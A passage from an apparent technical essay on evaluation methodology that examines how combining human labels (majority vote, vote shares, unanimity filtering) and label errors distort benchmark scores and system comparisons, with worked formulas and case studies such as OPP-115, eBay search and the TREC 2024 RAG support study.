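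Bonagiri and colleagues also report that in simulations their STABLEVAL scores consistently had less error than majority voting. In their table, however, STABLEVAL had more error with three labels per item, a very common number in practice. The squared error (in thousandths) was 5.71 for STABLEVAL, 4.78 for majority voting and 3.59 for Dawid and Skene. STABLEVAL had a large advantage over majority voting only when many of the simulated assessors were hostile or biased.

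When one vote decides an item's majority label, changing that vote changes the label, but this reorders the systems being evaluated only if their scores are close. One paper offers a proof that majority voting is unstable whenever one vote decides at least one item, but the proposition omits this condition. In one of the paper's datasets, one vote decided the label of about a third of the sentences, yet the ranking of systems never changed in the paper's tests.

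### Combinations that nobody chose

When an item can have several categories, a majority vote on each category can also produce a set of labels that no assessor chose. Suppose three law students label a privacy policy segment {first party, third party}, {first party, user choice} and {third party, user choice}. Each category has two votes, so the majority assigns all three. Scored against that set, a system that gives the same answer as one of the students has a recall of 2/3 and fails exact match.

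If the votes are {first party}, {third party} and {user choice}, no category has a majority and the reference label is empty. All three students thought some category applied, but the segment gets the same label as one that fits no category. A system then loses credit for agreeing with any of the students and is scored as correct if it leaves the segment blank.

One justification for voting category by category is that it always finds a set with the lowest total Hamming distance from the votes. In the first case, the full set is a sensible compromise because it differs from each vote by one category, for a total of 3, while any student's own set has a total of 4. In the second case, the empty set also has a total of 3 against 4, but only because Hamming distance counts categories missing from both sets as agreement. By Jaccard distance, the empty set is as far as possible from every vote,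 and any combination of the three labels is closer in total.

Voting on whole sets doesn't help in either case, because each set has one vote. Dawid and Skene's model could treat each set as a separate label, but ten categories make 1,024 sets, and the model would have to estimate about a million error rates for each assessor. Researchers can run the model separately for each category, but it may then also produce combinations that nobody chose. Adjudication suits such segments better, if there are few enough to discuss.

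### One corpus, several answer keys

Wang and colleagues measured how the rule for combining labels affects classifiers' scores on the OPP-115 privacy policies. They trained and tested four kinds of classifier on sentences from the policies, using answer keys made from one law student's labels, the labels two particular students agreed on, the labels all three agreed on, the majority labels, and the union of labels.

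Scores rose with the level of agreement in nearly every category. For the Other category, F1 rose from 0.82 with single students to 0.91 with full agreement. First-party precision rose by 7 points and recall by 8. Majority labels gave higher scores than union labels for every category, classifier and measure. The choice of classifier typically changed the results by no more than 0.02, while the choice of answer key changed them by 0.03 to 0.06. A reported improvement of 0.03 over earlier work could therefore come entirely from counting the same students' votes differently.

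The experiment can't show why the scores rose, because each answer key supplied both the training labels and the test labels. Cleaner training labels may have produced better classifiers, or the test may have become easier. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates these effects by scoring the same model against old and new labels, then keeping the new test labels fixed while changing the training labels. Some of Wang and colleagues' categories were also tiny. All three students agreed on only six sentences about Do Not Track, so in a test with ten parts, at least four had none.

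Tang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PolicyGPT*, used a far more lenient rule on the same corpus. They asked language models for the single best category for each segment and counted the answer as correct if any of the students had chosen it. Under this rule, GPT-4 was 97 per cent accurate. Tang and colleagues correctly argue that complex legal text can have several valid interpretations, but their rule would give every student a score of 100 per cent, whatever labels they had chosen. It also does not penalise a model for naming only one category when the segment has two.

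Tang and colleagues also excluded segments that the students had labelled Other whenever the model chose a different category. No model could miss an Other segment under this rule, so all three have a recall of 1.00 for that category. The paper compares the results with those of older classifiers that had to find every category in a segment. GPT-4 has a macro F1 of 0.97, and the best older classifier has 0.81. GPT-4 may well have been better, but the comparison can't show by how much.

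GPT-4's accuracy was 87 per cent on a second corpus, 10 points lower than on the first. Three people had discussed each disputed sentence in this corpus until they agreed on one label, so only one answer per sentence was acceptable. The texts and categories were also different, so the drop can't all be attributed to the scoring rule.

### Testing only on unanimous items

Some teams avoid the problem by removing every item on which assessors disagree. This raises scores because the remaining labels contain fewer mistakes and the remaining items are easier for models as well as for people.

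*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that, in the studies where people agreed relatively well, 13 language models agreed with a held-out person at a rate of about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. At those rates, overall agreement would be about 0.82 on a test set in which 70 per cent of the texts are clear. Deleting the ambiguous texts would raise it to 0.89 without any change to the models.

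Keeping only the items on which all assessors agree also narrows the test. In OPP-115, this would tend to keep plain statements that a site collects e-mail addresses and remove sentences about linked accounts, which test whether a system can tell first parties from third parties. A high score would then be little evidence that a classifier can handle the cases where somebody might want its help.

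Assessors can be unanimous about an item even when it is unclear. If 10 per cent of people would reject a label, three assessors will all accept it 73 per cent of the time, but ten will all accept it only 35 per cent of the time. Which items count as agreed therefore depends on how many assessors the team asked.

### Scoring against the shares of votes

A benchmark can also use the distribution of human labels as its reference. Plank recommends comparing a model's output with this distribution as well as with the most common label. To be compared with the distribution, the model has to give a probability for each category, or answer several times so that evaluators can count its answers.

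Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, propose measures that work much like accuracy and F1. They borrowed the idea from the analysis of satellite images, where one patch of ground may be partly water and partly land, and *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (2023) had already done something similar for precision and recall. In fuzzy set theory, an item can belong to a category to a degree between 0 and 1. Here that degree is Pᵢₖ, the share of assessors who gave item i category k, and Qᵢₖ is the model's prediction of it. The overlap between the two is the smaller of the numbers, which gives

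soft micro F1 = 2 Σ min(Pᵢₖ, Qᵢₖ) / Σ (Pᵢₖ + Qᵢₖ)

with both sums over all items and categories. If every share is 0 or 1, this is ordinary micro F1. If each item has exactly one category, so that the shares add up to 1, it becomes soft accuracy, the average over items of Σₖ min(Pᵢₖ, Qᵢₖ).

The Hemingway sentence about kindness had shares of 1 for trust, 2/3 for joy, and 1/3 each for sadness and surprise. A system that predicts 1 for trust and joy and 0 for the rest has a soft F1 of 2 × (5/3)/(7/3 + 2) = 0.77. A system that predicts 0.9 for trust, 0.6 for joy, 0.3 for sadness and 0.2 for surprise gets 0.92. Both match the majority vote, but the second scores higher on soft F1 because it also predicts that some readers will see sadness or surprise.

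The usual alternative is Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average. Kurniawan and colleagues prove that soft accuracy is never higher than 1 minus this divergence. If assessors split evenly on a yes-or-no question and a model predicts 20 and 80 per cent, soft accuracy is 0.70 but the divergence-based score is 0.93, which makes a poor prediction look nearly perfect. Kurniawan and colleagues recommend reporting both, with more attention to the soft measures when readers need to interpret the number.

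### Three votes are a noisy sample

Vote shares from three assessors are a poor estimate of how people in general would label an item. If half of all people would call a comment toxic, three assessors can never split evenly, and they will be unanimous a quarter of the time. The shares also preserve mistakes. If one of the three mislabels an item by accident, a model scores best by predicting that a third of people would choose the wrong label.

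Defenders of distributions can reply that a majority vote is just as noisy and hides it. If 60 per cent of people would call a comment toxic, the majority of three random assessors will say otherwise 35 per cent of the time. Noise in the shares can also cancel out when comparing systems, if the measure is right. The Brier score is the squared difference between the observed share P and the predicted share q. If the true share is p and K independent assessors vote, its expected value is

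E(P − q)² = (p − q)² + p(1 − p)/K

The last term doesn't depend on the prediction, so it adds the same amount to every system's expected score, and the better system still has the lower score on average. With three votes and an evenly split population, even a perfect prediction has an expected score of 0.083 instead of 0.

Soft accuracy lacks this property. Suppose 90 per cent of people would answer "yes" for each item, and three assessors label each one. A model that correctly predicts 0.9 has an expected soft accuracy of 0.85, while one that wrongly predicts 1 has 0.90. With few assessors, soft accuracy can therefore be higher for a model that gives no weight to the minority answer.

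The reply is weaker when assessors make mistakes. More votes make the observed share more precise, but if a guideline misleads a fifth of assessors, adding more assessors won't reduce that proportion. A team would have to recheck the labels first, as in VariErr.

### Separate scores for agreed and disputed material

Evaluators can also use a conventional score where people agree and a distribution score where they don't. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) tried this in *Rethinking Ground Truth* with 300 TikTok posts about a state election in Saxony. People had answered five yes-or-no questions about each post. Alpha was above 0.667 for whether the post was political and whether it concerned Saxony, so the researchers scored models against the majority answer with F1 on those two questions. Agreement was lower on intolerance and two kinds of entertainment, so they used the Brier score and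 Jensen–Shannon divergence for these.

The largest of three Qwen models was best or tied for best by F1 on both agreed questions. On intolerance, the medium-sized model predicted the human split better, with a Brier score of 0.12 against the largest model's 0.20 (lower is better). Ruiz and colleagues conclude that larger models often do worse than medium-sized ones when people disagree. Most of their Gemma results support this, but the largest Qwen model did best of the three on both entertainment questions.

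They also divided the material by question, not by post. Some posts surely struck every assessor as intolerant, and the distribution score mixes these with the disputed ones. Alpha can also be low because one answer is rare, so a question might land in the disputed group for that reason alone.

*GrowLoop* (2026), a system for evaluating conversations, separates cases by whether experts agree. Experts were unanimous on only about half of the responses. An automatic evaluator has to match the human judgment where experts agree, but elsewhere it only has to fall within the range of reasonable human opinions. This could work for ratings on a long scale. For a yes-or-no question, a split vote would make both answers acceptable, so the disputed cases could not distinguish a good evaluator from a bad one.

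### More items or more assessors?

All of these methods need several votes per item, which leaves less money for items. Suppose a team can afford B votes and uses them on N items with K assessors each, so that B = N × K. If s² is the variance between items and v² the variance between assessors judging the same item, the variance of a system's average score is

s²/N + v²/(NK) = (Ks² + v²)/B

For a fixed total number of labels, the variance of the average score is lowest when each item gets one label, because a label on a new item adds both an item and an opinion, while a second label on the same item adds only an opinion. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that, in practice, rankings were more stable with one rating for each of n documents than with two ratings for each of n/2.

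*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) challenged this as a general rule. The researchers simulated votes based on five real datasets, including judgments of toxicity and chatbot safety. They compared two simulated models, one that answered as the human population would and one that mixed in random noise. They then looked for the smallest number of votes that could show, at the 5 per cent significance level, that the first model was better. For every dataset, 1,000 votes or fewer were enough on at least one measure, and the design that needed the fewest votes almost always had more than ten assessors per item.

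Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five assessors are often too few. They recommend more items if a benchmark scores systems against the majority vote, and more assessors if it is meant to capture the range of opinion.

Those simulations treated every vote as coming from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the effect of one strict assessor on many items. The table gives the smallest successful budgets when 30 per cent of the worse model's answers were randomly changed.

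| Dataset and measure | Votes needed, assessors not tracked | Votes needed, assessors tracked | Assessors per item, tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Toxicity, F1 | 500 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Toxicity, error in vote shares | 500 | 1,000 | 20 |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 | 5,000 | 40 |
| DICES, F1 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 40 |
| DICES, error in vote shares | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

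The fivefold increase for accuracy on toxicity is approximate, because the researchers tested a few fixed budgets, with none between 1,000 and 2,500. The DICES rows also don't fit the simple advice, because even accuracy against the majority needed 40 assessors per conversation.

The simulations may exaggerate the need for assessors. In both studies, K is also the number of answers that each simulated model gives per item, so a larger K gives more precise estimates of both the models and the assessors. Sampling a model 40 times is much cheaper than hiring 40 assessors, but the published results don't separate the two effects. If the models' probabilities are already known and the measure is the Brier score, the difference between two models on an item is a linear function of the vote share. The variance formula then applies again, and the most efficient design is to collect one vote on each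 of many items.

However, one vote per item can't show which items are disputed, so a team that wants separate scores for them still needs many assessors on at least part of the data. It may also need many more than 1,000 votes to compare similar systems. A model with 30 per cent of its answers randomly changed is easy to tell from the original, but as a rule of thumb, halving the difference between two systems quadruples the number of items needed to detect it.

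## How wrong labels distort scores and comparisons

Adding items makes a benchmark score more precise, but the score can still be misleading if some of the reference labels are wrong. The size of the distortion depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the system makes the same mistakes as the assessors.

Calculating an error rate requires the assumption that each item has one true label. Some organisations ensure this by setting a rule. *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments* (Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues, 2018) describes eBay's guidelines, under which basketball shoes are not relevant to the query "basketball". The reason is that a shopper who wants shoes can easily add the word, while one who wants a ball can't easily remove the shoes from the results. Some shoppers would disagree, but a judge who marks the shoes relevant has still made an error.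 Nobody has similar authority to decide whether a comment is insulting. For such tasks, Chew and colleagues allow each assessor to have their own true label for an item, and an error rate is meaningless until somebody decides whose labels the benchmark should measure.

### From observed to true accuracy

Suppose each item needs a yes or a no. The system is right on a share A of the items, and a share e of the labels are wrong, independently of the system's errors. The system matches the label if both are right, which has probability A(1 − e), or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − A)e. Therefore

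observed accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e

and, solving for A,

A = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

If the observed accuracy is 0.90 and 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, the system's true accuracy, A, is 0.85/0.90, or 0.944. Its true error rate is 5.6 per cent, compared with an observed rate of 10 per cent. The score ceiling is 0.95, which is what a perfect system would score against these labels.

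To use the formula, a team has to estimate e, either by having experts recheck a random sample of labels or by having two assessors label the same items. If each assessor is wrong at rate e and their errors are independent, they disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of the items. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) had two web users' labels for each of 80,476 emails. The two labels differed for 10 per cent of the emails, which implies that about 5 per cent of each set of labels were wrong. Comparing two assessors' labels can't detect errors that both make.

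### Mistakes that the system shares

The correction also fails if the system repeats the assessors' errors. Let b be the share of items on which the system and the label are both wrong. For yes-or-no labels,

observed accuracy = A − e + 2b

With an observed accuracy of 0.90 and e = 0.05, the true accuracy A is 0.95 − 2b. If the system never repeats a label error, A is 0.95. If it repeats half of them, A is 0.90, the same as the uncorrected score. If it repeats all of them, A is 0.85, and the correction to 0.944 moved the score in the wrong direction.

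A system that learned from the same assessors' labels may well repeat their errors. If assessors always label a payment company as a third party, against the guidelines, the system will probably learn to do so too. Northcutt and colleagues suspected that large ImageNet models do something similar.

*Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) derived upper and lower bounds for cases where classifier errors and label errors may not be independent. Cormack and Kołcz show how wide such bounds can be. If 6 per cent of the labels are wrong, a spam filter that is wrong on 0.5 per cent of messages could have a measured error rate between 5.5 and 6.5 per cent. For a filter with twice as many errors, the range is 5.0 to 7.0 per cent, so the worse filter could have the lower measured error rate.

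*On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) gives a best estimate and a range of plausible values for accuracy, precision, recall and F-score. The method can handle several assessors whose errors depend on one another. It needs a model of how the labels go wrong, and a poor model can give a range that excludes the true value.

### Rare categories and whole sets of labels

Labels can be almost entirely correct overall but poor for a rare category. Suppose a category applies to 200 of 10,000 items, and assessors miss 20 per cent of these and wrongly apply it to 1 per cent of the others.

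| | Assessors mark it | Assessors leave it blank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category applies | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Category doesn't apply | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 258 | 9,742 | 10,000 |

Only 138 labels are wrong, so the labels are 98.6 per cent accurate. A perfect system marks the 200 true cases. The reference labels include 160 of them, so the system's measured precision is 160/200, or 0.80. Its measured recall is 160/258, or 0.62, because the 98 items that the assessors wrongly marked count as misses. Its F1 is 0.70.

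The 1 per cent of wrong marks lowers the perfect system's F1 more than the 20 per cent of missed cases does. F1 would be 0.80 with only the wrong marks and 0.89 with only the missed cases.

A flawed system might find the same 160 true cases as the assessors and repeat half of their wrong marks. Its true F1 would be 0.78, but it would score 0.90 against these labels, about 20 points more than the perfect system.

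If the category applies to a share m of the items, assessors miss a share u of the true cases and they wrongly mark a share v of the rest, the highest F1 for a system that gives the true answers is

F1 = 2m(1 − u) / (m + m(1 − u) + (1 − m)v)

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, derive the case where u and v are equal. They consider an individual expert scored against majority labels, but F1 would be the same if the majority labels were scored against the expert's. If a condition affects 1 per cent of patients and both error rates are 10 per cent, F1 is 0.15. An error rate of 10 per cent is a harsh assumption here, since the expert would diagnose the condition in nearly 11 per cent of patients. But much smaller error rates also matter when a category is rare. In the main dataset of *Empirical study of Machine Learning Classifier Evaluation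 Metrics behavior* (2022), 0.17 per cent of the items are fraudulent. By the formula, error rates of 1 per cent in both directions would limit a perfect fraud detector to an F1 of 0.25.

In multi-label classification, the ceiling also depends on how the metric combines the categories. Suppose five categories each apply to 30 per cent of items and another five each apply to 2 per cent. For each category, assessors wrongly label 3 per cent of the items it applies to and 3 per cent of those it doesn't, and the errors are independent. The F1 ceiling is then 0.95 for each common category and 0.56 for each rare one.

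| Measure | Perfect system's score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy per decision | 0.97 |
| Micro F1 | 0.91 |
| Macro F1 | 0.76 |
| Exact match | 0.74 |

Macro F1 is low because the rare categories get half the weight. If errors are independent, the ceiling for exact match is 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74. If the errors were concentrated in a few difficult items, more items would have all their labels correct and the ceiling would be higher.

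### How far label errors can move a comparison

People who use benchmarks often care more about which system is better than about the exact scores. Suppose systems X and Y answer the same items. An item adds one to X's lead if only X matches the label, and subtracts one if only Y does. Correcting a wrong label changes the lead by at most two, by turning a point for one system into a point for the other. If a share e of the labels are wrong, correcting them all changes the accuracy gap by at most 2e. So if X's accuracy is higher by more than 2e, X would still be more accurate on that test set with the correct labels.

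If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, X must lead by more than 10 points for this guarantee to hold. The bound applies to any measure that gives each item one point or none, but for exact match, e is the share of items with at least one wrong label. In the ten-category example that share is 26 per cent, so even a 50-point lead would not be enough. The bound doesn't apply to F1, as the flawed system's 20-point lead over the perfect one shows.

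The full change of 2e happens only if X and Y give different answers on every mislabelled item and X always matches the wrong label. When they give the same answer, correcting the label changes both scores equally. A team can therefore check which system is ahead by reviewing only the items on which they differ. Suppose X and Y differ on 100 of 2,000 items, and X matches the label on 70 of those and Y on 30. X leads by 40 items, or 2 points. Y can be truly ahead only if more than 20 of X's 70 wins depend on wrong labels, and reviewing the 100 items would show whether it is.

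Cormack and Kołcz compare filters by using an independent label to decide between them wherever they differ. The label only has to be more accurate than chance. *Binary Classifier Evaluation Without Ground Truth* makes the same assumption in a statistical test for ranking two classifiers.

If the label errors are independent of both systems' errors and equally common on all items, the earlier formula gives

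expected observed gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

A true lead of 2 points shrinks to 1.8 points when e is 0.05. The better system still scores higher on average, but chance can reverse the order of two close systems on a particular test set.

Cormack and Kołcz's results mostly fit this pattern. With web users' labels, the error rates of 17 filters ranged from 6.8 to 9.7 per cent. With labels that combined the filters' own outputs, which the researchers consider more accurate, they ranged from 0.9 to 5.4 per cent. No significant difference between filters changed direction. The gap between the best and worst filter was 4.5 percentage points with the combined labels and 3.0 with the users' labels. If the users' errors had been independent of the filters' errors, they would have reduced the gap only to about 4.0. Some of the users' errors may have coincided with the filters', or the combined labels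 may exaggerate the gap because the filters helped to produce them.

Label errors that are unrelated to the systems can also reverse their order if the errors are more common on one kind of item. In the rare-category example, suppose X finds 150 of the 200 true cases and wrongly marks 60 items, while Y finds 100 and wrongly marks 20. X makes 110 errors and Y makes 120. Against the assessors' labels, X's 50 extra finds give it a net gain of only 30 items on average, because 10 of them are mislabeled and count as errors. Its 40 extra wrong marks give it a net loss of about 39, since nearly all of those labels are right. Y therefore appears more accurate by about nine items. F1 against the same labels still ranks X first, at about 0.52 to Y's 0.42.

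In search evaluation, *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* simulated two kinds of label change in the TREC-4 collection and compared the results with a real second assessor's judgments. In the first, the chance of a change didn't depend on how highly the systems had ranked a document. Systems scored half or less of what they did under the real second assessor, but their order was similar, with a tau of about 0.92. In the second, the chance depended on that ranking, as it does in real disagreements. The scores were much more realistic, but tau fell to 0.87. The paper suggests that this second kind of change favours systems that return the same documents as other systems.

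A bias that adds the same amount to every score has no effect on comparisons. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) relies on this in an experiment where an automatic judge scores images from eight conditions. A test found no significant difference in the judge's bias between conditions, but with only 21 images per condition, the test could easily have missed one. The estimated biases differed by up to 0.084 points, so the judge's bias might account for an effect of about that size.

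### Label error and sampling error

A score also varies by chance, because the test items are a sample of all the items the benchmark could have included. For an expected score of 0.90, the standard error falls from about 0.0095 with 1,000 items to 0.00095 with 100,000. But if wrong labels have lowered the expected score from a true accuracy of 0.944, it is 4.4 points too low at either size.

Goldberg and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulated search engine. On average, 40 per cent of its top ten results are truly relevant. The judges correctly label 90 per cent of relevant results and 80 per cent of the others, so on average they call 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 48 per cent, relevant. Over 10,000 simulated experiments with 50 queries each, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true value only 5 per cent of the time. More queries would have made the interval narrower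 and centred it more reliably on 48 per cent instead of the true 40 per cent.

Independent label errors also make each item less informative. If true accuracy is 0.944 and 5 per cent of labels are wrong, a corrected score needs about 2.1 times as many items to be as precise as a score from perfect labels. Lam and Stork worked out how many more items are needed in general, and call the number surprisingly low for realistic error rates.

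The exchange rate assumes that the team knows e exactly. Suppose experts recheck 200 labels and find 10 wrong. Their estimate of e is 0.05, but values from about 0.02 to 0.08 are plausible. An observed accuracy of 0.90 then corresponds to a true accuracy between 0.92 and 0.98, even if the benchmark has a million items. The team can narrow this range only by rechecking more labels.

### Correcting a search metric

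Goldberg and colleagues' correction allows for different error rates on relevant and nonrelevant results. If G is the true share of relevant results, and judges correctly label a share r of the relevant results and s of the others, the share they call relevant is

j = Gr + (1 − G)(1 − s)

so

G = (j − 1 + s) / (r + s − 1)

The researchers applied this to eBay's search engine. Outside judges had rated the top three results for queries from January 2015 and for a new set of queries from February. The judges rated 62.6 per cent of the January results relevant and 63.9 per cent of the February results. The difference was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.011).

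An in-house expert then rejudged 143 of the ratings. The judges had correctly labelled 43 of the 59 results the expert found relevant and 67 of the 84 the expert found nonrelevant, which gives r = 0.73 and s = 0.80. The corrected scores are 80.5 and 82.8 per cent, so the gap nearly doubled. But each score now had a standard error of about 9 points, because r and s were estimated from so few ratings. The p-value rose to 0.84, and the researchers concluded that the improvement was an illusion caused by inaccurate judges.

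That conclusion depends on whether the judges were equally accurate in January and February. Goldberg and colleagues show that if r and s were known exactly, the p-value would not change, because the correction enlarges the gap and its standard error by the same factor. The difference loses significance only because r and s are uncertain. Their test adds this uncertainty separately for each month, although both months use the same estimates, from the same 143 ratings. If the judges were equally accurate in both months, a mistake in r or s would move both scores in the same direction and largely cancel out in the difference between them. The p-value would then be about 0.02, and the difference would remain significant.

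However, different people may have judged the second set, so the judges' accuracy may have changed. If they were 1.5 percentage points better at recognising relevant results, that would explain the whole difference. The example is a good reason to check the judges separately in each round, but it doesn't show that search quality stayed the same.

The correction gave an impossible result on a TREC collection from 2007. Ordinary judges had called 52.7 per cent of the best run's top 20 results relevant, but had recognised only 45 per cent of the documents in that run that experts considered relevant. Putting these figures into the formula gives a corrected score of 130 per cent. Goldberg and colleagues counted every difference between judges and experts as an error, but acknowledge that some were probably legitimate disagreements.

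*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* also tested how statistical significance changed with simulated new assessors and new samples of topics. For about a tenth of system pairs, the difference between the two systems switched between significant and not significant, in roughly equal numbers each way. New topics alone would have changed some of these results, so the assessors account for only part of the effect.

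### Scores above human agreement

A system can agree with the reference labels more often than people agree with each other without being better than a person. Suppose three assessors are each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, with independent errors. Any two of them agree on 68 per cent of the items, and their majority is right on 90 per cent. A system that is also right 80 per cent of the time, independently, will match the majority on 74 per cent. The system is as accurate as each assessor, but its score is 6 points higher than the agreement between two assessors because the majority labels contain fewer errors than an individual's.

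The automatic judge in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* had a kappa of 0.73 with the majority of four people, higher than the kappa between any two of them. Its kappa with each individual was between 0.53 and 0.58, within the range found between pairs of people. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judging scientific figures, reports a similar contrast. An AI agent was within one point of the average human rating 93.4 per cent of the time, while two people were within one point of each other 71.5 per cent of the time. According to the paper, these percentages measure different things. An average tends to fall between the individual ratings, so it is easier to get close to.

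A fair test of whether a system is better than people has to estimate how accurate the people are. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove an upper limit on that accuracy. Two assessors agree whenever both are right. If one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, the probability that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. Their average accuracy is therefore at most the square root of their average agreement, apart from a correction for small groups. If people agree on 81 per cent of items, their average accuracy is at most 90 per cent.

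The paper also proves that a system's true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the reference labels, as long as the system gives the true answer more often than any particular wrong answer when a label is wrong. Under that condition, a system that matches 93 per cent of the labels would be more accurate than the average assessor. On this basis, the researchers concluded that several models for sentiment and natural language inference were very probably better than the average human assessor.

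A system that imitates labelling errors can violate this condition. Suppose 8 per cent of the labels are wrong and the system repeats seven eighths of these errors. If it matches 93 per cent of all labels, 86 points come from correct labels and 7 from wrong ones. It is also right on the remaining 1 per cent of items, where the label is wrong, so its true accuracy is 87 per cent. That is below the assessors' upper limit of 90, so the score no longer proves that the system is better. Models trained on labels from the same kind of crowd workers who labelled the test are especially likely to repeat those workers' errors.

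A system can learn from people and become more accurate than they are. If assessors' errors are random, a system trained on thousands of examples can learn the general rule without learning the errors. Xu and colleagues cite a 1970 finding that simple models trained to mimic experts' predictions could outperform the experts. *Rule Writing or Annotation* takes the opposite view, treating an assessor's own F1 as an effective upper bound for a system trained on that person's labels. In its experiment, seven assessors marked noun phrases, and each resulting system came close to its own assessor's score. This would be expected if the systems mainly learned their assessors' habits, such as consistently misunderstanding where a phrase ends. It doesn't establish a limit for labels whose errors are random.

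Cormack and Kołcz found a filter that seems to have benefited from both effects. It was trained on web users' labels, about 5 per cent of which were wrong. Where it disagreed with the TREC organisers' carefully checked labels, a separate set of web users' labels matched the filter's significantly more often than the organisers'. The filter had evidently not learned all the random errors. But web users also called more messages spam than the organisers did, and the researchers defined the truth as the majority opinion of such users. Learning the users' broader idea of spam therefore made the filter more accurate by that definition, though not necessarily by the organisers'.

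Predicting the majority answer can also look like better judgment when no single true label exists. If 60 per cent of people would answer "yes" to each question, a system that always says "yes" matches the majority of five random assessors 68 per cent of the time, while another random person matches it only 54 per cent of the time. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study in which models had an F1 of 67 per cent on uncertain items and people had 57 per cent. They say the gap may be due to chance, but a system that has learned the usual answer should also beat individuals on average.

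They recommend reporting separate scores for items with different levels of agreement, and their chest X-ray results show why. Five radiologists supplied the reference labels, and three others served as the human comparison. In identifying support devices, such as tubes or pacemakers, the three radiologists had an average F1 of 0.72 on X-rays where the reference group had split three to two, and Gemini 3 scored 0.75. Where the reference group was unanimous, the radiologists scored 0.98 and Gemini only 0.76. Gemini's small advantage on the disputed X-rays is therefore not evidence of greater skill.

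A system that did well on the X-rays all five radiologists agreed on would have passed a harder test, but radiologists with the same training may all overlook the same faint sign. A system trained on similar radiologists' labels would probably overlook it too and be marked correct, while a system that noticed it would be marked wrong.

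## When a model disagrees with the human label

As systems improve, a growing share of the errors counted against them are cases where the system is right and the label is wrong, as with the overlooked sign on the X-ray. Suppose 5 per cent of a benchmark's yes-or-no labels are wrong, and the system's own errors are independent of them.

| System's true accuracy | Mismatches per 1,000 items | Mismatches where the label is wrong | Share |
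|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 230 | 40 | 17% |
| 95% | 95 | 48 | 50% |
| 99% | 59 | 50 | 84% |

As a system improves, it makes fewer errors of its own while the number of wrong labels stays the same, so wrong labels cause a larger share of its mismatches. Items with several defensible labels increase that share further, because the system can give a good answer and still not match. The share may be lower in practice if the system has learned the assessors' mistakes, because it will then match some of the wrong labels. Even so, bad labels could account for most of a strong model's counted errors, and someone has to reread the items to find out.

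### Rechecking disputed labels fairly

Automated methods can find suspicious labels, but people still have to decide which answer is right, and a careless review can favour the model or the human. Reviewers shouldn't know which label came from the model, because some people trust models too much and others too little. They should also be new to the items, since people tend to stand by their own answers. In VariErr, colleagues rejected more of an assessor's labels than the assessor did.

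The review should include some items on which the model and the original assessor agreed, mixed in with the disputed ones. If reviewers overturn a fifth of the undisputed labels, their verdicts on the disputed ones deserve less weight. Reviewing agreed items is also the only way to find errors that the model and the assessor share.

Forcing reviewers to choose between the human label and the model's hides ambiguity. If they side with the model half the time, each label may be right on half the items, or both may be defensible on all of them. Letting reviewers answer "both" or "cannot tell" can distinguish these cases.

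### The TREC 2024 support study

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) followed part of this design in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. The systems in the track searched for documents and then wrote answers that cited them. For each sentence in an answer, a judge read the first cited passage and decided whether it gave full, partial or no support. The study covered 45 submissions on 36 topics.

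NIST's assessors labelled 6,742 sentence-passage pairs from scratch on 22 topics. On the other 14 topics, they saw GPT-4o's label for each of 4,165 pairs and could keep it or change it. Their labels matched GPT-4o's on 56 per cent of pairs when they worked from scratch and on 72 per cent when they saw its label first. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the label counts in the paper, rose from about 0.34 to 0.57. Part of the rise may be because the two conditions used different topics.

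GPT-4o was more generous than the assessors. In the from-scratch condition, it chose "no support" for 18 per cent of pairs, while the assessors chose it for 35 per cent. In a third of all disagreements, GPT-4o chose "partial support" and the assessor chose "no support". The submissions ranked fairly similarly under either set of labels. Kendall's tau was above 0.79, so at most about a tenth of the pairs of submissions changed order.

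Thakur and colleagues then took about 15 disagreements per topic, 537 in all, and had an independent person label them from scratch.

| Independent person's label | Assessor worked from scratch | Assessor edited GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Matched GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |
| Matched the assessor | 31% | 37% |
| Matched neither | 18% | 11% |
| Kappa with GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Kappa with the assessor | −0.03 | 0.07 |

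Random guesses among three labels would match the assessor a third of the time, so 31 per cent is no better than guessing. More surprisingly, for edited labels, the independent person agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the assessors, who had seen GPT-4o's label and rejected it.

Some of the assessors' mistakes were obvious. One sentence claimed that Taylor Swift's romance with Joe Jonas was age-appropriate because both were 19. The cited passage gives both ages and calls the romance "perfectly age-appropriate", but the assessor chose "no support". Another assessor chose full support for a sentence about Swift dating Harry Styles, though the cited passage didn't mention Styles, perhaps because the assessor remembered the news. Thakur and colleagues found that people often overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of a sentence, or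 labeled a claim partially supported when it only shared a theme with the passage.

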